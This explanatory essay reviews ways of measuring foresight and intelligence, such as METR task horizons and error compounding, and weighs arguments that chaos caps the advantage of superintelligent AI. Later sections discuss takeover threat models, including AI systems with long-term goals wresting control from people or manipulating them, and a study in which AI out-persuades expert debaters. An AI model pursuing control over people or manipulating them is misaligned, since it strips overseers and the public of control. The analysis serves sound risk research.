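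The programming language used to measure the length of environments determines which ones carry the most weight. Hibbard shows how to build a language in which a chosen environment has the one-bit program "1", and therefore half the weight, while every other program starts with a long string of zeros. If the chosen environment is chess, a perfect chess program that can do nothing else scores at least 0.5, while an agent that excels at everything except chess scores almost nothing. Legg and Hutter expect IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to score very low, but they acknowledge that the choice of language can change how agents rank and say that nobody has found an elegant solution. They expect that switching between simple languages would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

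Hibbard notes that even with a reasonable language, lucky early choices in a few simple environments can count for more than good choices in very difficult ones. Weighting all environments equally would be worse. He proves that if every finite environment of a given size that never repeats a state has the same weight, all agents get the same score, including one that acts at random. Across that set of environments, the past doesn't help an agent predict the future, so foresight gives it no advantage.

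Universal intelligence also ignores how much computation an agent uses. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that checks every possible sequence scores the same as one that finds the same actions by backward induction. Legg and Hutter consider it superfluous or wrong to include resource limits in the definition. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score by considering every possible future interaction and taking the action with the best average result. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K(μ) exactly. A practical test has to sample environments and estimate their complexity. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a prototype of such a test and uses it to compare several artificial agents.

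### The size of a goal

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin measures the reach of an agent's goals instead of its rewards. He describes an agent's *cognitive light cone*, the region of space and time bounded by the most distant events the agent can measure, model and try to affect. He claims that the size and shape of this region define how sophisticated the agent is.

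Levin's diagrams show time on one axis and distance on the other, with the agent at the centre. A tick's region on the diagram is tiny because the tick senses only what is next to it and has little memory or ability to anticipate. A dog remembers a good deal but can't care about events two weeks ahead or several miles away. A human can anticipate decades ahead and may try to influence the whole planet. Levin calls the scheme semi-quantitative and says it needs much more work before researchers can readily apply it. He gives no formula for combining the distances in time and space into a score.

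We can test the idea with a ten-line program connected to a thermometer and a heater. Its goal is for the room to be at 20°C on 1 January 3000. Every minute it checks the temperature, uses a simple rule to predict how fast the room will cool, and turns on the heater if necessary. It measures, models and tries to affect something, and its goal is almost a thousand years away. But the computer will probably break within a few decades, and the temperature in the year 3000 almost certainly won't depend on the program. Changing the date to 4000 would move the goal another thousand years away without making the program more capable.

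In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) restate the light cone as the size of the goals that a system can "represent and pursue". They now give it many dimensions, including how complex the goals are and how many ways the agent can achieve them. These dimensions needn't increase together. A honey bee, for example, can navigate over a fairly large area but has limited reach in time.

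The new version handles the heater program better, because the program has only one means of reaching its goal. But Pezzulo and Levin give no rule for combining the dimensions, so we can't rank an agent with distant goals and few means against one with nearer goals and many means. They also write that, as a first approximation, an agent with a larger light cone is better at solving difficult problems flexibly. That approximation fails badly for the heater program if representing a goal is enough to make it count.

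One fix would be to count a goal only if the agent makes it substantially more likely. Suppose the saver has an 80% chance of reaching sixty-five with £100,000 if she keeps up her payments and a 5% chance if she doesn't. Her actions add 75 percentage points, while the heater program adds almost nothing to the chance of meeting its goal in the year 3000. This would measure influence over the future, which depends on circumstances as well as ability. A rich heir could improve the chances of many distant goals without being especially intelligent.

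An agent can also have a long reach while predicting very little. Levin observes that the cells of a healthy body maintain its organs for up to about a century, though individual cells often die much sooner, and that cancer shortens this horizon to perhaps a year. But a tissue can maintain itself for decades by responding to present damage, much as plants prepare for winter by responding to shorter days. Its light cone would then extend for a century without the tissue predicting anything that far ahead.

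### Scoring the predictions themselves

In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, David Gamez scores only predictions, to separate intelligence from the power to act. Suppose two agents each work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to do it. A measure based on rewards would give the stronger agent a higher intelligence score, although both had the same plan.

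An agent that can't detect colour shouldn't lose points for failing to predict it, so Gamez compares an agent's predictions with its own later internal states, such as the readings from its sensors. Each prediction is a set of probabilities. The comparison uses the Hellinger distance,

H = √(Σ(√p − √q)²) / √2

where p is the predicted probability of each outcome and q its actual probability. H is 0 if the two match exactly and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The prediction earns 1 − H. If the woman walking to work gives rain a 50% chance when it is certain, for instance, H is about 0.54 and she earns 0.46.

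Gamez adds these scores over all the situations the agent can tell apart, all its internal states and all the times it makes predictions about. He then multiplies the total by the ratio of the predictions' compressed length to their uncompressed length, so that easy, repetitive predictions count for less. He reduces the combined score for several environments if they resemble each other. He calls the result crystallized intelligence and its rate of change fluid intelligence.

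This is the only measure here that directly rewards predicting further ahead. Accurate forecasts for ten steps can score up to twice as high as accurate forecasts for five, whereas Guinn's definition doesn't specify how much more credit a longer forecast should get. An agent can't easily inflate its score by predicting the long-run average for every distant date, because repeated predictions compress well and the compression factor cancels most of the gain.

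Gamez points out that a system could inflate its score on his measure by creating many internal counters that go up by 1 at every step, then predicting their values perfectly. Compression reduces the credit for each counter, but the system would earn that credit in every environment, so its total could still be large. He suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the environment. That would help with the counters, but not with the 20 idle lamps, which are part of the environment.

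Like Guinn's definition, the measure can also penalize a useful simplification. The agent whose model replaces the two squares the gust could push it to with one square between them gets no credit for that prediction, because it never lands there. But an agent that predicts perfectly gets full credit even if it always chooses badly.

Gamez has tested the method on a small simulated agent in several mazes. The agent senses the squares around it and uses its experience to predict what it will sense after its next move. The test showed that a computer can calculate the score as such an agent learns, but predicting only one move ahead takes very little foresight. In larger environments, testers could not check every situation and would have to estimate the score from a sample.

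### Length in human working time

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a more familiar scale. He calls a system a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) A one-hour AGI would have to outperform experts at tasks such as exam papers and short articles, while a one-month AGI would also have to carry out projects such as writing a large piece of software.

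The definition gives no way to calculate t, because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks. The word "most" also allows serious gaps, since a system could beat experts at most month-long tasks and still fail at some that take a person ten seconds.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, made a similar idea measurable for a narrower set of tasks. It introduced the *task time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The original suite contained 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR estimates the horizon as follows:

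1. Find out how long each task takes a skilled person, by timing people where possible and estimating otherwise.
2. Have the AI agent attempt the tasks, usually several times each, and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a smooth curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. Read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or another chosen success rate.

The curve has the form

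success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The latest values are close to the limit of what METR can measure. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which uses a larger set of tasks, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's public tracker listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but doesn't consider them robust.

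A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works or how far ahead it looks. The time a task takes people can have little to do with how much lookahead it needs. An accountant checking 500 receipts may work all day without thinking beyond the next receipt, while a chess player with one minute on the clock may have to look ten moves ahead.

Feedback weakens the connection further. A programmer can write some code, run it, fix whatever fails and carry on, which is a form of receding-horizon control. An agent that works this way can finish a long task with short plans, and METR counts the task as a success even if the agent had to correct mistakes along the way.

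The time a person takes to do a task also includes reading, typing and arithmetic, which computers do much faster. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that some rote mathematics would take people an extremely long time and a machine very little. A calculator that could read its own input would have a time horizon of years on a suite of long additions, without any foresight.

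To measure lookahead, testers would have to keep the amount of work the same and change only how long an early choice takes to matter. In a maze, for example, a player might choose one of three keys at the start and reach the locked door after 10, 100 or 1,000 moves. If the moves in between are equally easy, and the player can tell from the map which key it will need, any drop in the success rate would come from the longer delay. METR's tasks are useful instead for estimating how large a job an agent can do on its own.

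Even for that purpose, the suite is limited. Ord notes that a program can score all the tasks, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and it has generous resources. METR examined failed attempts and found that agents seemed to struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information.

### From reliable steps to long tasks

A task can be long and still require no difficult decisions. What makes it hard is that the agent has to keep getting things right. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore

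n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance | Steps with a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress appear to slow down when the length of the tasks an agent can complete is growing exponentially. In exhaustive search, by contrast, ten times the computing power adds only a fixed number of steps to the search depth.

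The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If an agent with 99% success per step notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and it can complete 693 steps instead of 69. The formula also assumes that the chance of a mistake stays the same throughout the task and doesn't depend on earlier mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption with a task that required no planning and supplied all the knowledge the models needed. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

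All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. The accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the record caused some of the decline. When they inserted more wrong answers, accuracy fell further. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. Larger models were just as prone to it, but models trained to reason before answering were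 not.

Reasoning also let models complete far more steps within a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four additions, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. The models differ greatly in reliability, but the task requires looking only one step ahead, and a simple adding program could complete more steps than any of them.

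### Whether agents have a half-life

Ord applied the constant failure rate to METR's tasks, measuring length in minutes of human time instead of steps. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive material. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it again to complete two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

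If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates. The revised figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which reports METR's values as of March 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first published | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
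| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revised | 55 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction works well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and badly for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's curve, Opus 4.5 succeeds at 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, but with a constant failure rate it would succeed at only 9% of the longer tasks. In METR's 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant rate implies a factor of about three.

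People don't fit the pattern either. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may recover better from mistakes, but also that the data may combine people of different ability.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, because they would look the same if tasks simply differed in difficulty. Ord had drawn that conclusion about AI agents in a later post, which Zhao quotes. A falling failure rate is a natural explanation for Opus 4.5's results, since the hardest part of a task may come early.

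For example, suppose that Opus 4.5 never fails at half the tasks of each length, and that its half-life on the other half is 37 minutes. At 27 minutes, it succeeds at all the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. At 289 minutes, it still succeeds at all the easy tasks but almost none of the hard ones, or 50% overall. These are METR's two figures, although the failure rate within each task never changes. (Two kinds of task are too few for a realistic model, since in this one the overall success rate would never fall below 50%.)

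A 50% horizon of 289 minutes might mean that the agent has about an even chance of completing any five-hour task, or that it reliably completes half of them and reliably fails the rest. The difference matters to anyone who uses the horizon to decide what to delegate. METR's repeated runs point towards the second possibility. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of runs. They would expect about 60% if the runs were independent.

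Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row at a 30-minute task as often as it succeeds once at an equally difficult 60-minute task, because the total risk is the same. If the rate falls during a task, the single task that it completes as often as two 30-minute runs should be longer than 60 minutes, and if the rate rises, shorter.

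In METR's original suite, the matching task was only about 1.3 times as long for the median of the five most capable models. All five had results significantly below two, which suggests a rising failure rate. This held even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times, to avoid runs that failed for a shared reason such as a server fault. The newer suite gives weaker evidence. Zhao could compare runs started at different times for five leading models, and only three had results significantly below two. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten leading models did. None of the main tests found a significant fall in the failure rate for any model.

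A rising rate would fit with self-conditioning, but it has another possible explanation. Tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI agent, without the agent getting any worse as it works. Zhao notes that METR's data can't distinguish between these, because they never include the same task at several lengths. The results also assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. (The analysis is a preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, which Zhao then checked.)

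The choice of curve hardly affects the 50% horizon, but it greatly affects estimates of the horizon at higher success rates. If Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate and a half-life of 289 minutes, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take a person about four minutes. On the curve that METR fits, with the steepness implied by an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the 99% horizon is about seven seconds. METR says that it has too little data to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

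## Judging whether limited foresight means limited intelligence

The disagreement over how to measure foresight matters for the argument Guinn makes in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*. In its simplest form, that argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The better an agent's foresight, the more intelligent it is.
2. Foresight grows only with the logarithm of an agent's resources, such as computing power and precise measurements.
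3. Therefore, vastly greater resources make an agent only modestly more intelligent.

The argument works only if "foresight" means the same thing in both premises. The evidence for the second premise is about depth, meaning how many steps ahead an agent can search or forecast. But Guinn's definition of intelligence also includes choosing actions that achieve the agent's goals, which can be done well with very little depth. For example, an agent that looks one step ahead can keep Guinn's chaotic number x close to a target value by making small adjustments. A forecaster who can't adjust x soon becomes unable to predict it accurately, even with far better measurements.

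If foresight means depth, the first premise implies that the forecaster is the more intelligent of the two, even though it controls nothing. If foresight means success in reaching goals, the second premise requires evidence that success grows with the logarithm of resources, which chaos and search depth don't provide.

### Whether foresight grows only with the logarithm

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence defended something close to the second premise in a 2016 discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that nobody can simulate the world exactly, because the computation required grows exponentially with the detail and accuracy of the model. Forecasters therefore have to use simplified models, which are always slightly wrong, and they accumulate more error the further ahead they look. At some range the uncertainty swamps the forecast, and Lawrence concluded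 that this "places a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions".

Kaj Sotala quotes this passage in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) and accepts that prediction has limits. His main reply is that people may be nowhere near them. The width of the birth canal restricts the size of the human brain, and the brain also has to manage with limited energy and slow signals. These constraints have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out just where human biology does. (Sotala allows that returns may have been diminishing all along, but slowly enough for evolution to keep investing in intelligence.)

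His best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch before a given date. The organizers graded the estimates with the Brier score, which takes the difference between each outcome's estimated probability and its result (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and adds up the squares. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. After the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others.

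The superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. If foresight grew only with the logarithm of computing power, tripling the horizon would require cubing the power, for example from 1,000 units to a billion. Yet superforecasters have ordinary brains, and some spent only a few hours a day on many questions at once. They must have gained most of their advantage from better methods and knowledge.

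One of these methods was to break a question into parts. The superforecaster Bill Flack had to forecast whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. He first checked whether scientists could still detect it years after a death. He then listed the ways it could have got there. Israel might have poisoned Arafat, his Palestinian enemies might have, or someone might have contaminated the body later to cast suspicion on Israel. Each additional route made a positive result more likely.

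Sotala expects a machine to go further, because people's mental simulations seem to hold only about three causal factors. He describes a professor who predicted how Poland's move to a market economy would go from inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. A bigger model could have included the government's caution, but only if somebody had realized beforehand that it mattered, which is the frame problem again.

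The tournament is weak evidence about forecasts ten years ahead. Sotala himself cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who agree that long-term political forecasts have practically zero validity, meaning that nothing observable now is reliably connected to the outcome. He replies that validity depends on the forecaster. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology identified what to measure. Some consequences may also be predictable even when their cause isn't. Few people foresaw the attacks of 11 September 2001, but afterwards a good forecaster could estimate whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

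The weather fits the second premise much better. Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts appear to have improved linearly over the years. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder. The premise describes some systems and methods well, but it isn't a general law, because backward induction and independent subgoals both let the length of an agent's plans grow much faster than the logarithm of its computing power.

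### When a small advantage is enough

Even if foresight grows that slowly, the conclusion doesn't follow if a small gain in foresight brings a large gain in results. Guinn concedes that it can, since a trading program that predicts five seconds further ahead than its rivals dominates the market, and a chess player who occasionally finds a better move wins most games.

Guinn still thinks machines are unlikely to outsmart and manipulate people, as Bostrom fears they might, partly because their advantage will be modest and partly because people can use other machines as tools against them. The trading example undermines the first reason, because the program needs only a modest advantage.

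To see how small advantages add up, suppose two rivals meet in a series of independent contests, and the better one wins each with a probability of 52%:

| Number of contests | Chance that the better rival wins most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 90% |
| 10,001 | 99.997% |

The average lead grows in proportion to the number of contests, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. After 101 contests, the better rival leads by 4 on average, but luck typically shifts the lead by about 10 in either direction. After 10,001 contests, the average lead is 400 and luck shifts it by about 100.

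These figures depend on the contests being independent. If a fund makes 1,001 investments that all succeed or fail according to whether one war breaks out, it has in effect made a single bet, and its chance of coming out ahead is still 52%. The outcome also depends on how many times each side must win. A bank guard who stops 52% of burglary attempts has only a 0.14% chance of stopping ten in a row, so the burglars have the advantage if they need to succeed only once. Small advantages are decisive when an agent can spread its stakes over many separate decisions, as in trading, but they matter much less in a choice that a government makes once.

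Even when nobody can predict far ahead, someone who predicts slightly further than everyone else can have a large advantage. For example, chaos may prevent every trader from predicting prices more than a few seconds ahead, but a trader who can predict one second further ahead than the others can still take most of the profit.

### Long-term goals and Swedish test scores

Some defenders of the argument accept that machines will far outperform people in many fields, but expect the machines’ advantage to fade as goals become more distant. Barak and Edelman used this idea in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) to question scenarios in which people lose control to an AI system with long-term goals of its own.

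Barak and Edelman reason that the further ahead a forecaster looks, the more skill the best possible forecast takes and the less accurate it is. Eventually the system becomes so unpredictable that no model beats a simple rule of thumb, and a brilliant forecaster has no advantage over anyone who knows the rule. They cite Tetlock's advice to forecasters to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, where effort helps most.

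Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If the AI chief executive has a good strategy that it can explain in terms of revenue or market share, an AI adviser could suggest the same strategy to the human. To outperform the human-led company, the AI would need a strategy that nobody else could understand, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after an enormous number of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman think such strategies lose most of their value when events are unpredictable, and they doubt that a board would trust one blindly.

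As evidence, they use the average scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, grouped by later occupation:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
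| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman classify the executives and politicians as having longer horizons, measured in time or in the number of people involved. These men scored lower than the doctors and lawyers, although the heads of large companies earned about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

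Heninger and Johnson dispute this inference in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). They argue that a chaotic system doesn't necessarily require less skill, because it is difficult to find good rules of thumb and learn when to use them. But each bit of extra intelligence brings less improvement. If companies have to trade off intelligence against something else executives need, such as charisma, the scores would look much as they do.

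A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose a board chooses the best of 1,000 candidates by giving equal weight to cognitive ability and two unrelated qualities. On average, the winner's ability will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 if the board considered only ability. So even when ability matters as much as each of the other qualities, most leaders won't come from the top 0.1% in ability.

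The Swedish data also contain a trend that goes against Barak and Edelman. Among chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the company. The head of a large company has to deal with more people, which is part of what they mean by a longer horizon. (Larger companies may simply attract more applicants.)

Barak and Edelman think it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer executives, because companies that pay executives so much would presumably have hired such people already. But companies can only hire people who exist, and scores within the human range are weak evidence about what an agent far outside that range could do.

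Sotala cites evidence that more able people achieve more, even near the top of the human range. One study has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people, some for decades. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter had earned a patent. In a group selected for ability found in one person in 10,000, 19% had. Barak and Edelman could accept this evidence, since they classify engineering and science as short-term work whose results others can check. Their data are compatible with Sotala's, and neither set measures how much a cleverer leader improves a company.

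Barak and Edelman also argue that individual intelligence matters less than what people achieve together. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on other people's work, and a future AI would face people with AI tools of their own. AI Impacts doubts that this would be enough against a superintelligent system. Many things that people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic situations. On this view, their argument is a reason to expect a smaller gap in ability, but not to expect almost no gap.

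### Growth that does not settle into noise

The advantage fades only if a system returns to its long-run average whatever its starting state, as the weather does within a few weeks. Wealth and technology can instead keep growing for centuries, and an early lead can last or widen. Suppose two investors start with £1,000 each, and one earns 5% a year while the other earns 6%. After 50 years they have about £11,500 and £18,400. Neither could have predicted the price of a single share in the fiftieth year, but the second investor has 60% more money. An agent that wants resources in the distant future can therefore benefit from skill today, even if it can't foresee the details. Growth must stop eventually, but the limit may be far off.

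A defender of Barak and Edelman could reply that the predictable part of growth follows simple rules. Anyone can learn to save and reinvest, and people who use more elaborate strategies are more likely to mistake noise for a pattern. This reply is good for investors but weaker for technology, where growth comes from discoveries that take skill to make. A simple rule like "do more research" isn't enough to produce a vaccine.

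Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very good at research. An AI system could then pursue a long-term goal through a series of short-term projects that each make full use of its ability, just as the saver provides for retirement one year at a time. Whether people could keep up would depend on whether their own AI tools were as good at those projects and did what people wanted. The unpredictability of the distant future wouldn't tell us whether either condition held.

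### Plans that avoid the unpredictable

Heninger and Johnson make the most rigorous case that intelligence has a ceiling in some tasks. They say a machine may have little room to outperform people because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well, like predicting a pinball's path for more than a few bounces. Chess falls between these extremes, so machines have overtaken people at it. They also argue that proving a system is chaotic proves that it offers diminishing returns to intelligence.

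AI Impacts applies this to stories in which a superintelligence makes a remark that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with the machine in control of the world. No intelligence could carry out such a plan, because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic.

Limited foresight rules out plans that rely on unpredictable facts. In a forum discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, under the heading *The Power of Intelligence*, one commenter pointed out that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to cope with whatever comes. Expert pinball players likewise try to keep the ball where they can control it. Heninger replied that the limits might matter more for an oracle, a machine that only answers questions. Another commenter thought that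 even an oracle could avoid the limits if people asked it for plans instead of predictions, because it could suggest ones that don't depend on unpredictable facts.

An outdoor concert six weeks away is an example of how much such a plan can save. Suppose the concert earns 100 points if the day is dry and nothing if it rains, and the chance of rain is 30%. Without a forecast, the organizer averages 70 points. Hiring a marquee takes 10 points off the score but keeps the rain out, so she gets 90 in any weather. A perfect forecast would raise her average to 97, because she would hire the marquee only for wet days. The marquee therefore recovers 20 of the 27 points she loses by not knowing the weather.

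AI Impacts accepts much of this. It notes that engineers can sometimes remove chaos from a system or make it irrelevant, and that designing or planning something tends to make the world more predictable. Planned forests and cities, for example, are usually simpler than ones that grow by themselves.

Other agents are harder to plan around than rain. One commenter on *The Power of Intelligence* argued that chaotic systems should be easy to steer, since a tiny nudge can have a huge effect. Another replied that steering works only while the agent doing it keeps intervening, and that opponents can correct its nudges or make their own choices random. For example, a penalty taker can't predict which way a goalkeeper will dive if the goalkeeper decides by coin toss. Randomizing protects against being outguessed, but it doesn't help against a rival that runs faster or has more players.

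Taken alone, the argument from chaos would also imply that people could not build bridges or land on the moon, yet they have done both in the same chaotic world. To place the limit of intelligence close to human ability, the argument must also assume that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Nobody has shown this, and continuing progress in science is evidence against it.

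A commenter on the same essay illustrated the difference with a machine that imitates 10 trillion unusually clever people, all cooperating and thinking at 100 times human speed. It wouldn't be omniscient, and if the two-week limit is right it couldn't predict next month's weather, but it could do an enormous number of things that people can't. Whether or not anyone can build such a machine, the example shows that the impossibility of predicting everything doesn't rule out an agent that does much better than people.

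### Forecasting against the market

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made testable predictions from the idea of low ceilings. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

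The 2026 football World Cup tested forecasting on events that no model could have seen in training. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared the forecasts of four AI agents with web search to the probabilities implied by betting odds. Over 104 matches, the market had a Brier score of 0.469 and the best agent 0.471. In the 32 knockout matches, the market and the agents each picked the side that went through 24 times.

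*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven language models on the same matches and found no statistically significant differences between them. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.497 with forecasts made two hours before kick-off, compared with 0.498 for the bookmakers' final odds. (The two studies report different scores for the betting market on the same matches, so their figures aren't comparable with each other.)

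These ties are hard to interpret. In the first study, the agents' probabilities stayed close to the market's, and an agent that copies the odds will tie with the market regardless of its own judgement. Skill also has little effect on scores in football forecasting. If one side truly has a 60% chance of winning a match that can't end in a draw, a forecaster who knows this still averages 0.48, barely better than the 0.5 they would get by treating the match as a coin toss.

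A betting market is also harder to beat than the trained people in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it pools information from many gamblers and their computers. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a skilled forecaster could improve on a busy prediction market by only about 0.01 to 0.03. An AI system could therefore tie with the market and still beat most individual experts.

Older models have been compared directly with people. *Foresight Arena* lists 2024 results from ForecastBench, which asks questions about real events. Superforecasters scored 0.096, while the best language model scored 0.136, or 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast. (This version of the Brier score runs from 0, the best score, to 1, so always answering 50% scores 0.25.) Superforecasters were clearly ahead then, but today's models are much more capable. The World Cup studies are consistent with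 Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, but they don't test it directly because neither compares AI with trained people on political events.

### Persuasion at machine speed

Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulating others, and gave the example of trying to get a dog to give up a bone. AI Impacts gave a more technical reason to expect a low limit on this ability. Chaos in networks of neurons can make their activity unpredictable in less than a second, so a machine couldn't simulate a particular person's brain and try out arguments on the copy. It suggested looking at how well the most capable human persuaders do.

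*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI directly with expert human persuaders. The team, mainly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

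The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

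| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No human persuader did reliably better than the AI. The highest estimate for any of them was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

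The second experiment also helps explain the gap. The debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write replies of 54 words on average, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The AI therefore won by presenting more information in the time available, which didn't require deeper foresight or a simulation of anyone's brain. The result also fits the pattern of diminishing returns, since writing more than five times as many words per reply, with almost no delay, made the AI only about 40% more persuasive. That was still enough to beat every group of experts, which again shows the difference between absolute depth and relative advantage.

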